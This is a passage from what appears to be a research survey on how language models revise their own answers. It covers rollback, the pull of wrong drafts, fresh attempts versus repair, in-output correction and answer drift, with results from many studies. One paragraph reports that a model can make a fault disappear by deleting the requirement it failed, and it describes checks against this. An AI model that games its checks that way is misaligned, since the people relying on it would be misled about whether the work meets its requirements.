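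GuardedRepair limits which answers change but not how much of each one changes, and one of its prompts tells the model to solve the problem from scratch. Its checks also suit word problems with numerical answers. For written answers, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) describes a system that asks a model to patch only what has failed, carry any changed numbers through the answer and keep the rest. Unless the task was to change the length, the patch must keep at least half of the draft's length and 30% of its numbers. It must still meet every word limit and other explicit requirement that the draft met. It also may not introduce a year that doesn't appear in the conversation, which is a crude test for one kind of silent replacement but takes little compute. If the patch fails any check, the system keeps the draft.

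A model can remove a fault by deleting the requirement it failed to meet. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes safeguards against this for models that repair formal problem descriptions used by a solver program. A repair must reduce the total weight of the serious faults without creating one in an area that had none, and it must not reduce the number of goals. One version of the system restores the last working description if the repaired one no longer runs or has no solution.

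Rollback, which restores an earlier version, is especially useful when revision continues for several rounds. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) computes an error score after each round from the disagreement among five sampled solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and its judgement of whether each step follows from the last. It restores the previous version if the score worsens by more than 0.1 and stops if the score changes by less than 0.05. If the answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, it stops and chooses the version with the best score. It allows at most three rounds.

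Removing rollback lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.1%, and the share of problems on which the score worsened by more than 0.1 rose from 8.2% to 15.6%. A fourth round did not help. The evidence for these settings is fairly weak, because the drop in accuracy is about 12 of 440 problems, and GPT-4 both wrote the problems and answered them. The score also comes from the model's own judgements, so rollback can restore the wrong version. Even with these rules, Wu and colleagues' system corrected 78.3% of arithmetic errors but only 54.2% of false premises.

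### A bounded repair procedure

The following procedure combines these findings. The experiments tested its parts in different systems, and none of them tested the whole.

1. Before any revision, save the first answer and fix the limits: the sources the model may use, the parts it may change, the checks a new version must pass and the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues found little benefit beyond three rounds. The saved answer is the default, as in GuardedRepair.

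2. Have the model write the answer in separate, numbered steps and list the inputs and earlier steps that each one uses. Separate steps raised the share of error-free prefixes from 30–45% to 60–80% in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. The list makes it possible to find dependents later.

3. Look for a reason to revise, using an outside check where there is one. Treat a warning as a reason to look further and not as a verdict, because most of the answers that Xia's warning signs flagged were right.

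4. Localise the first faulty step. If there is none to be found, stop and return the first answer. When the Thought-ICS experiments returned the latest attempt at that point instead, about half of the answers that had been right at first ended up wrong. If two steps are equally suspect, choose the earlier one, because a prefix that still contains the error makes correction much less likely.

5. Check what the suspect step rests on before changing it. The largest visible error was almost never the cause in Song and Cai's graphs, and repairing it alone let the remaining errors grow.

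6. Remove the faulty step and its dependents, and have the model write replacements from the sound material that remains. Tyen and colleagues got their corrections by deleting the faulty text, without describing the fault to the model. If there is no reliable record of dependents, remove everything after the fault.

7. Copy all the other steps across by program instead of asking the model to reproduce them. Instructions to make minimal changes left edit precision below 45% in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. Don't cap the size of the edit so tightly that it excludes dependents, or the result may resemble the Homer Simpson answer that Gao and colleagues describe.

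8. Accept the new version only if it fixes the fault, passes every check that the old version passed, drops no requirement and brings in nothing from outside the permitted sources. The first three conditions follow *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, and the last extends the rule about years in *Ask Before You Answer*.

9. If the new version fails, restore the old one and try again from step 4 until the rounds run out. Then return the first answer and state that a doubt remains. Keeping the last attempt instead broke 77.4% of the right answers that reached this point in the Thought-ICS experiments.

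10. If the new version passes, stop, and report which step was wrong, what replaced it, which dependents changed and what evidence supports the change. RARR's extracts do this for the evidence, and a reader who has already acted on the old answer needs the rest.

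## Starting again from the same evidence

A system that can't find the faulty step, or keeps failing to repair it, can still discard its old answer and start again. In full recomputation, the model receives the same information basis but nothing it wrote the first time. If B is the information basis and D₁ the first derivation, the new derivation comes from the distribution P(D | B). A revision made with the old text in view comes from P(D | B, D₁), which can be a very different distribution.

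### Three versions of a second attempt

The simplest version is one fresh attempt with the same model and prompt. If the model gets a question right with probability p, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p)p, and the chance of the reverse is p(1 − p). These are equal, so replacing every answer with a fresh one leaves expected accuracy unchanged. A fresh attempt helps only when something, such as a failed test, has identified answers that are probably wrong.

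A second version makes many independent attempts and picks one by a vote or with a selector, a program or model that scores the candidates. If p is 70%, three attempts include at least one right answer 97.3% of the time and at least two 78.4% of the time. If p is 30%, those figures are 65.7% and 21.6%. A perfect selector would always pick a right answer if there was one. A vote can succeed with only one right answer in three, but not if the two wrong answers agree.

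The third version rewrites the whole answer with the old draft in the prompt, as Self-Refine does. It may change every sentence, but it isn't full recomputation, because the model conditions each word on the draft. In the desk example, the 34 and the 206 are still in the prompt while the model writes its new calculation. A model starting from the report alone would repeat the error only if it made the same slip again.

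When an answer is already known to be wrong, the choice between revising and restarting depends on how c, the chance that a revision fixes it, compares with the chance that a fresh attempt at the same question succeeds. A fresh attempt is usually less likely to succeed than the model's overall accuracy suggests, because wrong answers are concentrated on hard questions.

The argument for restarting is that revising a faulty draft tends to repeat its faults, while fresh attempts make more independent errors. If a good selector can then find the right answer, and the attempts use about as much computation as revision would, restarting is the better choice, though each part of this argument needs checking.

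### The pull of a wrong draft

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the pull by planting wrong drafts in the prompts of 11 models. It used eight tasks: four sets of AIME and HMMT mathematics competition problems, the science questions in GPQA, general-knowledge questions, a test of reasoning about code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. The eight open models were tested on every task, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were tested only on mathematics because of the cost.

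The drafts for each task came from the three open models that did best on it, so a model sometimes saw its own mistake and sometimes another model's. The researchers kept only questions that these three had answered correctly at least twice and incorrectly at least twice, so the drafts were plausible attempts at solvable problems. The prompt told the model to check the draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a complete solution, reusing any sound ideas. Each model answered each question 16 times with a draft and 16 times without.

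| Model | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft | GPQA, no draft | GPQA, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 58.2% | 35.7% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
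| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 16.9% | 78.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 78.5% | 43.4% |

Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on mathematics, and several lost more on other tasks. A second wrong draft often lowered scores further, taking Qwen3-32B down to 25.5% on the Game of 24. The exceptions were mainly weak models that gained slightly on the 2024 HMMT problems. The proprietary models lost much less. The HMMT 2025 set has only 21 problems, so GPT-5's loss there is little more than one problem. Stronger models have also appeared since, so the effect, though clear for the open models, is much less certain for the best current ones.

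The Game of 24 shows directly how a wrong draft influences later solutions. The player must combine four whole numbers, using each once, to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. By this measure, solutions written with a wrong draft in view were closer to that draft than fresh solutions were, so the models were borrowing its structure although they had been asked to check it. They still did so when Cheng and colleagues removed the permission to reuse ideas.

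A correct draft also influences a model's answer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 76.8% on the HMMT 2025 problems when shown a correct draft, 58.6% with no draft and 20.5% with a wrong one. That is a correction rate of 20.5% for wrong drafts and a corruption rate of 23.2% for correct ones. If both rates held over repeated rounds, accuracy would fall from 58.6% towards about 47% under Liu and Meng's formula. The forecasts for the other three competition sets are similar. All of these forecasts are rough because the drafts came from other models.

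Cheng and colleagues averaged 16 runs in which GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, and found that its accuracy gradually fell. The accuracy of majority voting among independent answers from the same model rose steadily as the number of answers grew.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models do worse with a wrong draft only because they fail to notice the error. They labelled the draft as incorrect several times in the prompt and told the model not to copy its final answer. On HMMT 2025, this warning brought Nemotron-32B's score back to 77.1%, close to its score without a draft. But GPT-OSS-120B's score fell to 40.0%, lower than with an unlabelled wrong draft.

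General-knowledge questions were an exception. With the warning, Nemotron-32B scored 80.3% on them, compared with 67.2% when it answered without a draft. These are multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain may come from ruling out an option, as in the oracle experiments of Huang and colleagues.

The researchers also repeated the comparison using only cases where the model had judged the draft incorrect. In these cases, the Nemotron models often matched or beat their scores without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored just 33.9% on HMMT 2025, against 57.2% without a draft on the same problems. This comparison favours the models because it leaves out every case where they missed the error. An incorrect draft can therefore lower some models' scores even when they recognise that it is wrong.

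The model cleaned up the draft before using it in one of two ways. In the first, it revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revision in its context. In the second, it wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, used the plan to select the draft's useful steps, and solved the problem with only those steps in its context. GPT-OSS-20B's score on GPQA recovered from 16.9% to 33.3% with the first method and 43.7% with the second. The second method sometimes did better than using no draft, as with Nemotron-32B, which reached 92.0% on HMMT 2025. But it takes three calls to the model, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% on GPQA with a single call and no draft.

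The third remedy was training. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 worked examples, half with right drafts and half with wrong ones. The examples taught it to reuse a draft that passed its check and otherwise to solve the problem as if it had never seen the draft. Accuracy with a wrong draft rose by 1.9 to 23.1 points across the four competition sets. Accuracy with a right draft fell by 22.5 to 27.7 points, to roughly what the untrained model scored with no draft. Training had apparently made the model less likely to use any draft, right or wrong, and on three of the four sets accuracy fell far more with right drafts than it rose with wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right final answers raised accuracy with a wrong draft by 1.9 to 5.0 points.

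Leaving the draft out is simpler than any of these remedies, and for the models that suffered most, it usually worked better.

### How independent are fresh attempts?

Fresh attempts don't have access to one another's output, but they use the same model, prompt and evidence. If the report gives the headcount as 240 when it should be 204, every attempt will start from 240. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of question, it is likely to do so in each attempt.

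On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B got 47.0% of its single attempts right. If every question had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, five attempts would have included a right answer 95.8% of the time. The actual figure was 80.1%. Some questions were much harder for this model than others, and extra attempts at the hard ones raise the success rate slowly.

Five attempts with the same wrong draft in view did far worse. At least one was right only 42.9% of the time, compared with 47.0% for a single attempt without the draft. Fresh attempts are far from fully independent, but the evidence still strongly favours them over rewriting for this model.

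### Choosing among the attempts

Even if one attempt is right, something has to select it, and the earlier AIME results showed that models are unreliable at choosing among their own solutions.

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) trained separate models to choose and to revise. They used Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the work is now mainly of historical interest, but it compares two kinds of revision unusually directly. They trained the models using only problems with known answers, without human corrections or a stronger model.

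They first sampled 96 solutions to each training problem and retrained the solver on the correct ones, repeating this until accuracy stopped rising. They then trained a reward model to score solutions by how likely they were to reach the right answer. Its scores were fairly accurate for finished solutions but too low for unfinished ones. If the solver usually failed at division, for instance, the reward model predicted failure before the first step of any problem that involved division.

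The researchers trained a second reward model to judge individual steps. From each step in a solution, they sampled eight continuations and labelled the step as sound if any reached the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging steps from 73% to 81%. The second reward model was less accurate than the first at judging finished answers, 80% against 85%, so the researchers used the first to choose between answers and the second to locate errors.

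The training data for the two kinds of revision also came from these samples. For global refinement, the researchers paired a wrong solution with a correct solution to the same problem. For local refinement, they marked the first bad step in a wrong solution and paired that solution with a correct continuation from the step before. The global refiner could abandon the draft's approach, but it still saw the draft, so it was rewriting rather than recomputing.

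Neither kind helped much when applied to every answer, because the refiners often changed correct ones. The larger model did better on answers known to be wrong.

| Method, on wrong GSM8K answers | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| Global refinement | 28.1% |
| Local refinement | 28.3% |
| At least one of the two | 41.2% |

Havrilla and colleagues say the two methods solve largely different problems. By subtraction, 15.2% of the wrong answers were fixed by both methods and 26.0% by only one, for a total of 41.2%. If the methods had succeeded independently, the total would have been about 48%, so their successes overlapped more than chance would predict. The methods do complement each other, but trying the same one twice might also have fixed some extra answers.

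One of the paper's examples shows why global refinement, which rewrites the draft, can succeed where local refinement fails. The draft's steps are all valid up to a division by a fraction, which the model is bad at. Local refinement has to attempt that division again, while global refinement can find a method that avoids it. In the opposite example, the draft is right until a simple slip near the end. Local refinement fixes the slip, but global refinement has to redo everything.

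The researchers got their best result by generating one global and one local refinement and using the reward model to choose among these and the original draft. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 65%. This method uses three solutions, so the fair comparison is with the best of three independent attempts, chosen by the same reward model. On GSM8K the refinements beat this baseline by up to nine points, and with a perfect selector the advantage would have reached 13 points. On SVAMP, a set of shorter word problems, best of three was much more competitive.

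A model trained specifically to revise can make better use of three attempts than one that starts from scratch each time, which is good evidence against always restarting. The result is weaker evidence about models that have only been prompted to revise.

### Real feedback and placebo feedback

To repair an answer, a model has to read the old draft as well as the question, and it may write a critique before the new answer. This extra computation is easy to leave out of a comparison. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson and colleagues examined whether self-repair still benefits programs written by models once that computation is counted. According to İşcan's *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), they found that using the same effort to generate more independent samples could outweigh the gains from repair.

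İşcan separated the parts of the feedback to see which helped. The experiment used three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 290 pairings of a model with a programming task. In each pairing, eight earlier programs had all failed the public tests. The model then wrote four more programs under each of several conditions. A pairing counted as solved if at least one of the four passed both the public tests and a set of hidden tests.

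| What the prompt added to the task | Pairings solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Results of failed tests | 15 |
| The failing program, that instruction and the failed tests | 26 |
| The failing program, that instruction and placebo advice | 11 |
| The failing program and that instruction | 8 |

The placebo was a list of general statements about requirements, with the same layout and number of items as the real test results but no information about the fault. With the real results, 22 pairings were solved that were not solved with the placebo, while seven were solved only with the placebo. The benefit therefore probably did not come only from a second look or from extra text in the prompt.

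Showing the model its failing program without test results worked worse than starting fresh. Fresh attempts solved 25 pairings that this condition missed, while the reverse happened in seven. The instruction to correct the program doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding it to an otherwise fresh prompt made little difference. The failing code could be anchoring the model, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but it also made the prompt about three times as long. İşcan does not claim to have separated these effects.

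Adding test results let repair catch up with fresh attempts. Each method solved 26 pairings, but only six pairings were solved by both. The tie doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. A later analysis put the difference at up to 4.4 percentage points in either direction, a wide range when each method solved only 9%. The choice of tasks may also have put fresh attempts at a disadvantage, because it excluded every task on which any of eight earlier attempts had passed the public tests.

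The main limitation is that the models are very small. In a separate sample of 60 pairings, the placebo did slightly better than real test results, succeeding alone in three pairings while real results succeeded alone in one. These are too few cases to overturn the main result, but they don't confirm it either.

The experiment also shows the danger of choosing programs by public tests alone. For 42 pairings, fresh attempts produced at least one program that passed the public tests, but for 16 of these, no program also passed the hidden tests, so choosing this way would have meant accepting a faulty program.

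### One after another or side by side

With a fixed budget, a system can make its attempts in sequence, each building on the last, or in parallel. Suppose a reliable checker stops the process at the first right answer, and a fresh attempt at a question succeeds 30% of the time. Four parallel attempts will include a right answer 76% of the time. One attempt followed by up to three repairs will succeed 64% of the time if each repair has a 20% chance of working, and 85% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Sequential revision is better only if a repair is more likely to work than a fresh attempt, and wrong drafts in the prompt can easily make it less likely to work.

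Several comparisons have favoured parallel attempts, including the one in which GPT-OSS-20B declined. Huang and colleagues found that voting beat debate when both used the same number of responses. In a review of earlier work, İşcan notes that Snell and colleagues use extra samples as the baseline in their research on allocating computation. İşcan also cites a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that repair over several turns could do worse than independent sampling with the same output budget. Parallel attempts can also run at the same time, so the user waits less.

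Informative feedback may give sequential repair an early lead. After two rounds of İşcan's experiment, repair with test results had solved 17 pairings, compared with eight for fresh attempts. But the fresh attempts solved four new pairings in each of the first two rounds, then seven, then 11. Every round used the same prompt, so the expected number of new successes could not rise, and the increase must have been due to chance. Fresh attempts would normally have solved at least half of their 26 pairings by the second round, which would have made the lead much smaller.

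Repairing and restarting can take different amounts of computation even when the number of attempts is the same. In this experiment, the repair prompts were more than three times as long as the fresh ones. For a long report, restarting can take more computation, because the whole report has to be written again, while a repair may need only a few new lines.

### When to repair and when to restart

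Repair is the better choice when an outside check gives specific information about the fault and most of the answer doesn't depend on the faulty part. A restart is better when nobody can find the fault, when the whole approach is wrong, or when repeated repairs keep failing in the same way. It also suits short answers, which take little work to produce again, and questions where a vote or a reliable test can choose between attempts. Neither repair nor a restart helps if the evidence they both use is wrong.

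Repair may also work better when the draft is closer to success. Repair with test results solved eight fewer pairings than fresh attempts when the best failing program passed none of the public tests, but ten more when it passed at least a third of them. İşcan found this pattern only after seeing the results, and in later trials on the near misses, the most promising kinds of feedback did no better than a placebo. It is reasonable to guess that near misses are worth repairing, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

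The methods also differ in how much checking people have to repeat. Suppose the finance team has confirmed the rent and the personnel team has confirmed the hiring plan. Local repair can leave both lines unchanged, while a fresh answer has to be checked again, even if the figures are the same. The fresh answer may also arrange the calculation differently, so the old checks no longer correspond to particular lines. None of these experiments measured the rechecking, which could easily cost more than the computing in a long document.

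The system can get some of the benefit of a restart without this loss by working out the answer again with the draft hidden, then comparing the two versions line by line. It keeps the old text and its checks where the versions agree, and looks for the fault where they differ. In the desk example, a fresh calculation would give 36 leavers where the draft has 34, and the rent would match. Agreement is only weak evidence that a line is right, though, because the same model may make the same mistake twice.

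## Correction in the middle of reasoning

Recomputing an answer takes a second call to the model and a program that decides when to make it. Many models also correct themselves within a single output, without either. A model might write that 34 people will leave, then write "Wait, 15% of 240 is 36" and reach an answer of 188 desks.

This is a different task from answering a second prompt that asks for a review. A review prompt tells the model to look for a fault. In the middle of a derivation nothing does, and the likeliest continuation after "34 people will leave" is to subtract 34 from 240, so the model has to interrupt itself. It can't take the 34 back either, so everything it writes afterwards is conditioned on text that contains the error. (In Thought-ICS, a program stopped the model and deleted the faulty steps.)

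Correction in the middle of reasoning is hard to measure because nothing marks where the revision begins. An experimenter who prompts a model twice can compare the two answers to get c and γ, but in a single output the model may correct itself before it has given any answer. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by planting an error at a known location.

### Planting an error in the model's own text

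In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered this opening, for example by moving a decimal point (1.5 to 15), swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The first model continued from the altered opening as if it had written it, and Llama 3.1 405B checked the final answer against the known solution.

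Every model also continued the same set of altered openings from another model. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K. Only QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 were marketed as reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering.

| Model | No planted error | Error in the model's own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
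| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The two large ordinary models recovered in more than 40% of cases without being asked to check anything. In one example, overtime pay in the problem is 1.2 times the normal rate, but the planted text uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated with 1.5, then pointed out that the rate in the problem is 1.2 and redid the step. QwQ did much worse when it continued another model's opening, apparently because the unfamiliar style didn't trigger its usual self-checking.

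These scores count every correct final answer, even when the model never says it has corrected an error. Silver and colleagues warn that the test may be too easy, because a model would rarely make the planted mistakes itself and some of them directly contradict the question. They also could not be certain that every company hosting the models presented the altered opening as the model's own text. This matters because whether a model corrects an error can depend heavily on who appears to have written it.

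### The same error in a user's message

A model that carries on past a planted error may be unable to see it, or able to see it and not doing so. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented each error twice. In one condition it stood in the model's own unfinished reply. In the other the identical words stood in the user's message, and the model began a new reply. The blind spot is the share of the ability shown in the second condition that goes missing in the first:

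blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply)/(accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The three sets of errors were 286 wrong answers to trivial questions such as 1 + 1, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with a planted mistake, and 448 solutions with a mistake that a language model had made itself. The table gives average accuracy for models without reasoning training. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

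| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Genuine model mistakes | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Across 14 open models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's average on its own errors rose from 4.5% to 79.3% after "Wait" was added, compared with 89.4% with the reasoning mode on.

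The 18.3% in the second row is in the same range as Silver and colleagues' results for ordinary models on GSM8K, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Silver and colleagues emphasise that ordinary models correct themselves at all, while Tsui emphasises how much more they could correct.

The "Wait" result is easy to overrate because every item in the benchmark contains an error. In effect, the word was added only to answers already known to be wrong. The test therefore measures a correction rate but cannot measure a corruption rate, which would require right answers. If "Wait" also led a model to abandon sound work, adding it everywhere could lower accuracy, as the prompts to find problems did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

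The two conditions also differ in where the error falls in the conversation, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this from who wrote the error. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a fresh reply and can solve the problem from the beginning without detecting the error.

The gap is also much less informative about mistakes that models make unprompted. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them into a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test, so they could have caught those errors the first time. The rest may have been beyond them. Tsui describes the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail in use.

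### Where the habit comes from

Tsui attributes the gap to training data. People who write example answers for a model normally submit clean ones. In five widely used collections of such examples, the median number of correction words (such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on") per example was zero. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models, which learn from this kind of text or through reinforcement learning, had a measured blind spot near zero and sometimes below it.

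To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces. More than 98% of them were unrelated to mathematics, yet the share of GSM8K errors planted in its own output that the model corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. This suggests that the traces taught a general habit rather than facts about arithmetic. Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

That figure slightly overstates the effect of the training. Accuracy on errors in a user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K. That accuracy is the denominator in the blind spot calculation, so its fall also made the blind spot smaller. The blind spot on GSM8K fell from 97% to 35%, but it would have fallen only to 44% if accuracy on users' errors had held steady.

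Tsui also compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, in the two conditions. The average difference between them is a direction that represents whose turn it is in the conversation. Shifting Llama's activations in this direction at the last word of the error raised the share of its own GSM8K errors that it corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way. This part of the study covered only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

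### Training models to correct themselves

If missing examples cause the problem, one remedy is supervised training on traces in which a right answer follows a wrong one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found two weaknesses in this approach. The mistakes in the traces may differ from those the trained model makes, so it may practise correcting errors that aren't its own. The model can also learn to give its best answer the first time and leave it unchanged, instead of learning to correct mistakes.

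Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts collapsed in the same way, even when the researchers gave a bonus for improvement and credited the first attempt with part of the second's reward. Their method, SCoRe, therefore trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, which blocks this collapse. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

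Kumar and colleagues let the models continue for ten attempts at MATH problems. The untrained model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, never beat its own first attempt. A model trained on pairs of wrong and right answers didn't improve after its second. The model trained with SCoRe improved slightly after its second attempt and then levelled off. SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest for correction in the middle of reasoning, because it trains correction across separate attempts, with a prompt between them.

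*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) presents a method for training models to correct errors within a single derivation. It sorts the steps into three types. A solution step carries the reasoning forward, an error-detection step states that the previous step was wrong, and a fixed step replaces the wrong step. In the desk example, these might be "34 people will leave", "that multiplication is wrong" and "36 people will leave".

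Training again has two stages. In the first, the model sees a sound beginning with a right and a wrong next step, and learns to prefer the right one. In the second, the wrong step is already in the text. The model learns to prefer a continuation that flags and fixes it over one that builds on it, such as "240 minus 34 is 206". The loss for one example is

loss = −log σ(β[R(fix) − R(carry on)])

R is the logarithm of how many times more likely a continuation is under the model being trained than under a frozen copy of it. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as training makes the fix more likely relative to continuing without it.

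The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The two training stages together raised accuracy by an average of 1.11 percentage points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K. A version that added GPT-4o's explanations of each error gained 1.36 and 0.87. But the first stage alone, which teaches no correction, gained 0.90 and 0.31. Learning to correct therefore added only about 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K without the explanations, or roughly half a point on each with them. Some gains on two outside tests were much larger, but the first stage often accounted for most of the improvement there too.

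On Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained with *S$^2$R*, the earlier method for training verification and correction, flagged 54.6% of the wrong steps, while the model trained with the new method flagged 33.2%. Yet the new method's model scored 51.0% on MATH, compared with 48.7% for *S$^2$R* and 50.4% for the model before any of this training. The researchers suspect that the older methods taught models to correct too readily.

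### What reflection changes

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep writing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what this extra text does. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematical problems from each of eight open reasoning models and used another language model to find every point where a solution reached a candidate answer. People judged 94% of a sample of these points to be correctly identified. A reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next.

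Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed exactly the same. Usually, less than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would be more useful.

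The 2% understates how often reflection corrects a wrong answer, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time and reflection raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Only 20% of the first answers were wrong, so reflection must have corrected at least an eighth of them. That isn't negligible, but it is a modest gain given that reflection can use up to half of the computation.

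The definition also leaves out the kind of correction in Silver and colleagues' experiments. If a model writes 34, changes it to 36 and then reaches 188 for the first time, the correction comes before the first candidate answer, so it isn't part of any reflection.

In a training experiment, Kang and colleagues cut long solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two ordinary models on each version. The training sets had equal numbers of tokens, so the six-answer set had only about half as many problems as the one-answer set. Models trained on the six-answer set were still 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the one-answer set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for 0.3.

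Kang and colleagues suggest that models learn several routes to the same answer from long traces. The models may instead have learned to correct themselves earlier, before committing to an answer, and this method of counting would record that as a better first try. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Kang and colleagues also tried stopping a model once it had produced a few plausible candidates. This cut reasoning tokens by 24.5% but lowered accuracy on these tests by up to 2.9%, about as much as reflection had raised it.

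### Leaving the right answer

Reflection can also do harm. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines answer drift as a reasoning trace in which the last candidate answer is wrong but at least one earlier candidate was right. For instance, a model might correctly reach 188 desks, then wonder whether the report's 240 staff already include the 30 new people, leave those 30 out and finish with 164. Like a bad review, answer drift corrupts a right answer, but it does so within one output.

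Ordinary reinforcement learning handles such traces badly. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each receives a reward r. The training signal for a solution is

A = (r − the group's average reward)/(the group's standard deviation)

Every token in the solution gets the same advantage, A. If a trace reaches the right answer and then moves to a wrong one, the whole trace counts as a failure, so training discourages the steps that led to the right answer as well as the steps that led away from it.

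Lee and colleagues' method, DASH, divides each trace at its candidate answers. A segment that ends in a right answer gets credit, and one that ends in a wrong answer gets a penalty that grows towards the end of the segment. Each repeated confirmation of the same right answer gets less credit, because rewarding every confirmation would encourage endless checking. Lee and colleagues mostly tested DASH on a model with 4 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematical problems.

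| Training | AIME 2025 | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 46.1% | 55.65% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 56.95% |
| GRPO with DASH | 47.2% | 57.48% |
| DR-GRPO, which removes a bias related to length | 50.3% | 58.13% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 47.5% | 59.45% |

DASH raised the average for both methods, by 0.5 and 1.3 points. Adding it to GRPO also improved two other models, by 1.5 and 4.1 points. But on AIME 2025, where Lee and colleagues report that right-to-wrong drift was most frequent, DASH lowered the stronger method's score by 2.8 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop could be chance, but it fits poorly with the claim that DASH works by preventing drift.

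Their two worked examples show a somewhat different failure. The untrained model reaches the right answer several times, keeps checking it, and runs out of space before giving a final answer. This resembles the unreadable answers in Chen and colleagues' study more than a changed answer. The remedy is to stop sooner, and after training with DASH, the model checks once and answers.

Lee and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies with similar findings. Long and colleagues found that self-checking rarely caught errors and that suppressing it reduced token use by 20.3%. Zhou and colleagues studied cases in which more reasoning turned a right answer wrong. In over 67% of them, expressions of doubt appeared before the model abandoned its approach. This figure doesn't show whether the doubt was a cause of the harm or just a sign of a hard problem.

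### How much applies to newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Partial recovery from planted errors | Seven open models, the strongest being DeepSeek-R1 |
| Large gap between a model's own errors and a user's | 14 open models without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Little or no such gap | Open reasoning models, including a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 |
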